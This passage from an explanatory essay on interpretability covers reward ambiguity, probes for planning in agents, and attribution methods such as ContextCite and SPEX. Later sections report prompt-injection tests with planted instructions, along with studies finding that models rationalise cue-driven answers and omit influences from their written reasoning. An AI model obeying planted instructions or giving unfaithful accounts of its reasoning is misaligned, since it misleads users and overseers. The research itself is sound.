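The last row can be adapted to every policy, so any reward whatever is compatible with any behaviour. A natural response is that the other rows are contrived and that we should prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity is not enough. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Any pair that produces $\pi$ is also a way of describing $\pi$, since one can run the planner on the reward. The true pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy:

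$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c.$$

But the contrived pair in the second row needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines that award a point for following it. Calling that reward $R_\pi$ and its planner $p_g$, we get

$$K(p_g,R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c' \le K(p,R) + c + c'.$$

The contrived pair is thus at most slightly more complex than the true one, and may well be simpler. The true pair has to separate the agent's goals from all its mistakes in pursuing them, which takes a longer description if the agent is as irrational as people are. For an agent as simple as the robot, the constants $c$ and $c'$ could still determine which pair is simpler, so the argument is stronger for complicated agents.

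Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner, such as one that acts nearly optimally. That assumption is more plausible for a trained agent than for a person, because training favours policies that collect reward. But it doesn't determine the reward, since every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. And the CoinRun agent was nearly optimal for the training reward on the training levels, but it ran past the coin on other levels.

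Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing the agent's policy in more environments can't remove the ambiguity, because the same constructions work for the larger policy. Suppose the robot is told that charging now costs 6, and it heads straight for the exit. The first row of the table predicts this correctly, while the second row, as it stands, does not. But the second row's reward can be restated as one point for doing whatever the first row predicts, and the two rows then make the same prediction.

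The ambiguity does not affect prediction, since pairs that give the same policy in every state make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to know what the robot will do can use whichever pair is most convenient, and the first row is the only one she can apply to a new building without listing the right actions in advance. The ambiguity matters when someone wants to help an agent get what it wants, because the second and third rows describe robots with identical behaviour and opposite desires. Armstrong and Mindermann consider machines that learn human preferences by observing people. Such a machine could not determine from behaviour alone whether a person's choice was a preference or a mistake. They think that fairly simple assumptions about what counts as a mistake would solve the problem, but that observation cannot supply those assumptions.

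### Plans inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns policies, so it does not rule out evidence from inside the agent. A robot that calculates 8.5 and 4 and acts on the larger number differs internally from one that stores a threshold of 60 per cent. If engineers could find the two numbers and swap them, the first robot would head for the exit at 30 per cent battery, while the second has no such numbers to swap.

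*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates an agent that plays Sokoban in this way. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and since boxes can't be pulled, a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with. It might have learned only habits, such as pushing a box whenever a target lies beyond it.

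The researchers first trained probes, simple models that predict some fact from a network's activations. For a planning agent, these are facts about the future, such as where a box will go several moves later. They then followed how these predictions formed inside the network before the agent moved. Finally, they altered the activations that seemed to represent a plan and found that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. This step matters because a probe might find information that the network never uses.

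Bush and colleagues call this the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan. The internal plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to do better with extra time to compute before acting, which is another sign of planning. The planning process resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at once. LIME could have identified which squares of the warehouse affected the next push, but it has no access to the activations that represented later pushes.

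A plan is much closer than a list of weights to what people want when they ask why an agent did something, but it can still leave the agent's goal unclear. If someone found a plan inside the CoinRun agent on a training level, the plan would end at the far right, where both the coin and the wall are. To find out which one the agent was heading for, the researcher would have to move the coin and see whether the plan changed to follow it, or find a separate representation of the coin and alter that.

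## Explaining text written by language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Someone who asks the model to summarise a report, or to answer a question from a set of documents, may want to know which passages led to a particular statement.

LIME can't explain text written by a language model as it stands. It needs one number for every altered copy of the input, such as the probability of "spam", but a language model given an altered document writes another text. Each word of that text depends on the words before it, so one early change can alter everything that follows. Prompts can also be very long. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia articles that averaged 166 sentences and ran to as many as 872. LIME's default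 of 5,000 copies would mean running a large model 5,000 times on text of that length.

Removing single words also leaves broken sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that this damage produces noise instead of information about the model's reasoning, so its version of LIME includes or omits whole sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text. On text classifiers, its explanations scored 34 to 135 per cent higher than standard LIME's on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a ranking separates the right items from the rest. However, the weights then depend partly on the text this second model adds.

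### Scoring the answer the model already gave

ContextCite gets its single number by holding the original answer fixed. It asks how likely the model would have been to write that same answer from an altered context, meaning the material supplied along with the question. The program splits the context $C$ into $d$ sentences and describes each altered copy by a string $v$ of $d$ ones and zeros, where 1 means that the sentence stays. If $Q$ is the question and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the number to explain is

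$$f(v)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p\bigl(r_i \mid C_v,\,Q,\,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}\bigr),$$

where $C_v$ is the context without the deleted sentences. The model doesn't write anything new here. It reads the old answer and returns the probability of each token. To explain one statement within the answer, the program multiplies only the probabilities of that statement's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place.

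These products get very small. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005. If a deletion lowers each token to 0.8, the product falls to about 0.000014. A linear fit to the raw probabilities would hardly reflect the difference, so ContextCite converts each product to log-odds, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$. Here, the log-odds fall from −5.3 to −11.2.

The program makes copies of the text, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and calculates the log-odds for each copy. It then fits a linear surrogate with Lasso, the penalised regression that LIME uses to select words. Each sentence's weight in the surrogate is its attribution.

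In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences, although an ordinary regression would need at least 99 to determine all its weights. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of copies Lasso needs to find them grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The model can process all the copies at once, but the explanation still takes about 32 times as much computation as the answer.

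Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights all copies equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call the surrogate global, though it covers only deletions from one context, for one question and one answer. As in the equally weighted fit for "not good", a sentence's weight is an average over all the copies and may differ from the sentence's effect in the full prompt.

### How well the weights predict deletions

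Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the weights on up to 1,000 examples from each of two question collections and one collection of news articles to summarise. They deleted the sentences with the highest weights and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the weights correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With only 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on gradients, similarity of meaning and attention. Attention, the numbers that set how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token, did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

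The rankings were good for sentences and less good for single words, which depend on one another more strongly. But a rank correlation measures only order, so a surrogate that understated every effect by half would get the same score.

Testing with planted instructions measures accuracy more concretely. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document for a model to obey. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest weight in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 per cent of handwritten attacks and 85 per cent of attacks composed by an optimisation program, but there were only about 20 examples of each. The paper's summary figure of more than 95 per cent is therefore too high for Phi-3-mini. These attacks are also favourable cases for the method, because one passage has an unusually large effect on the answer.

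Low weights are harder to interpret. When Llama-3-8B was given an article about the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin and named his party, no sentence in the article got a weight above 0.04, whereas the top weight in a summary of a news story was 34. The weights for the Askin article may be low because the model had learned his party in training and didn't need the article, or because the article mentioned the party many times.

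Suppose $m$ sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 3 if at least one of them remains and −3 otherwise. A sentence then makes a difference only in copies that lack all the others, so its weight is $6/2^{m-1}$. Each weight is 3 with two such sentences, about 0.4 with five, and about 0.01 with ten. Lasso may well set weights as small as 0.01 to zero, and then no sentence has any weight even though the answer depends entirely on the article. Deleting the whole article would show whether the weights are small because the sentences repeat each other or because the model had already learned the fact in training. The probability of the answer would stay high only in the second case.

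Documents from a search engine often repeat one another. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) fits a linear surrogate to such documents, using at most ten model calls per document. It assumes that the documents are independent, which it acknowledges is unrealistic.

### Passages that matter together

Some questions require several facts, such as which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. For the answer, Steven Wilson, ContextCite assigned weights between 1.46 and 1.82 to four sentences. These weights don't show whether the model needed the sentences together or whether any one of them would have been enough.

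SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, introduced, adds terms for combinations. Their opening example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that weigh each word separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive effects of their own. SPEX's surrogate has the form

$$\hat f(m)=\sum_{k}(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}\,\hat F(k),$$

where $m$ marks the parts that a copy keeps, $k$ marks a set of parts, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts how many members of the set the copy keeps. The program adds the coefficient $\hat F(k)$ if that count is even and subtracts it if the count is odd.

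For the review "not good", the coefficients are 0.45 for the empty set, 0.25 for "not", −0.05 for "good" and −0.15 for the pair. The full review keeps one word from each single-word set and two from the pair, so only the single-word coefficients change sign. The sum is $0.45-0.25+0.05-0.15=0.10$, which equals the model's output. Without the pair's term, the formula is LIME's equally weighted fit, which was wrong by 0.15 on every copy.

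Listing all combinations is impractical for long inputs, since 128 sentences form 341,376 groups of three. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter. It chooses which parts to delete so that it can find those combinations with methods from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. It handles about 1,000 parts. Kang and colleagues report that it reproduced model outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that do not account for combinations. In one context of 128 sentences, the strongest group of three it found consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

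Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. They asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, and the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley" combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have over-fitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. That hypothesis about training is plausible, but SPEX shows only which words the answer depended on.

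SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many for an equally accurate surrogate. The researchers found in two tasks that when a large combination of parts matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs and then extracts the combinations from them.

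Across four data sets, ProxySPEX's surrogates were about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate than Lasso fits without combinations. They kept improving with extra copies after the Lasso fits had stopped. But the experiments used between about 1,800 and 7,200 copies for an input of 128 parts, and the surrogates needed around 200 terms to keep their accuracy, which is too many to take in at a glance. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that SPEX transfers easily between models but has been tested on only a handful of data sets. It also questions comparing SPEX's combinations with human annotations that only list relevant words.

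### Cheaper and longer-range attributions

ContextCite fits a new surrogate for every answer. AT2, the method introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), instead fits one formula for a whole language model. A model has many attention heads, components that each distribute attention over the earlier tokens in their own way. AT2 uses deletions in a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each head. To explain a new answer, it adds up the attention each sentence received, weighted by these learned values. It performed about as well as methods that make new deletions for every answer. However, AT2 needs access to the model's internal numbers, so it does not treat the model as a black box.

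Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that surrogates have no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when passages interact. Their algorithm estimates the effect of removing each token by itself from the full prompt. Measuring this directly takes one model call per token, but the algorithm keeps the error to about $\varepsilon$ with a number of calls proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is.

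The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that the effects of interactions between tokens shrink rapidly as the interactions get more complicated. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Their method also requires derivatives of the model's output, which users of a commercial model usually can't get. Even an exact answer to their question can mislead if two sentences state the same fact, just as deleting only "awful" or only "dreadful" had no effect on the review that contained both.

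Long conversations raise another problem, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *ContextCite*. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the model's previous sentence, so deleting the year from the document may hardly affect the stated age. *Tokengeist* (2026) deals with such chains in conversations with AI agents by tracing a statement to earlier passages and then tracing those passages in turn. With ContextCite used for each step, at 64 runs per step, this repeated tracing improved every measure for all four models tested.

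### Which reasoning steps change the answer

Many recent models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so researchers can alter it as they would a document. AT2, for example, can attribute an answer to sentences in the reasoning. But deleting a sentence from the middle of the reasoning leaves a text that the model would probably never have generated.

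In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead tested the effect of each sentence in a chain of reasoning by letting the model continue differently. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning, 20 in all, with an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence, the model wrote 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. They then compared the final answers from the two sets, keeping from the first set only the continuations in which the model had replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning.

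The importance of sentence $S_i$ is the difference between the two distributions of answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr],$$

where $T_i$ is the replacement, $A'$ is the answer that follows it, and $A$ is the answer that follows the original sentence. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are the same. If 40 per cent of the answers are right after a replacement and 90 per cent after the original, with one wrong answer making up the rest, it is about 0.75.

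Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back over earlier work had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, made calculations look most important. The two results are compatible because once the model has chosen a method, it will usually carry out the same calculation even if it has to start the sentence again, so the choice of method affects the conclusion more.

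In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Sentence 13 of the model's reasoning introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer. The chance of a correct answer had been falling from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. The forced-answer test didn't detect this rise, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

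Bogdan and colleagues compared these results with a test inside the model, in which they blocked attention to one sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The two measures of how sentences affect each other were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. They call the work preliminary, and it covers only ten problems and one main model. The method can also undervalue a sentence if the model would have reached the same answer through different reasoning. Its estimates are uncertain where the model nearly always writes the same sentence, because few of the 100 continuations then contain a real alternative.

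### The model's own account

A language model's written reasoning seems to explain its answer without a surrogate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful to the extent that its stated steps correspond to the mechanism that produced the answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful because it includes steps that did not affect the answer or omits something that did.

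Researchers sometimes alter a model's reasoning to look for steps that don't affect its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes work from 2023 in which language models could still reach the correct answer after researchers had cut their reasoning short or inserted errors.

To look for omissions, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B when the remark is included, reliably enough to rule out chance, the remark affected the answer. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models could write reasoning to rationalise an answer they had taken from a superficial cue. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic examined reasoning models and gave their finding as the title of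 their paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Bogdan and colleagues cite this paper as one reason not to assume that written reasoning matches what happens inside the model.

Reasoning models seem to give more faithful explanations than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up study, cites a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason. It adds that the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which relied on the model's tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, for example by checking whether a model gives and justifies the same answer to two contradictory questions. Reasoning models did better there too, but were still not entirely faithful.

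*Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes before answering may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap in open-weight models. A user who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the reasoning mentions.

Some researchers object that these experiments test whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. Critics make the same objection to LIME, and it is correct in both cases. A planted hint can show that the answer depended on something the reasoning left out, but not how the model used it.

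### When the two accounts agree

Suppose a bank employee gives a language model the file of the applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €15,000, together with an email in which a manager asks for fewer loans this month. The model recommends refusal and gives as the reason that her debt is more than 40 per cent of her income. If a surrogate accurately predicts the effect of deleting parts of the input, and it gives the email a large weight and the sentence about her debt almost none, then her debt probably did not lead the model to recommend refusal.

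If LIME gives the debt a large weight and the email almost none, its explanation matches the model's written reasoning. This is evidence that the debt mattered, but the written reasoning adds less than it seems to, because debt is an obvious thing to mention in any refusal. If the model mentioned debt in 95 per cent of the refusals that depended on it and in 60 per cent of those that didn't, a mention would multiply the odds that debt mattered by only about 1.6.

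The surrogate gives more direct evidence of what the recommendation depends on, but only within the text supplied. It can't show whether the model compared the debt with her income or only reacted to the word "owes". The written reasoning does state a rule, and the employee can test it by changing the debt in the file to €12,000 and running the model several times. If the model keeps recommending refusal, it was not following that rule, even though the surrogate and the written reasoning both pointed to her debt.
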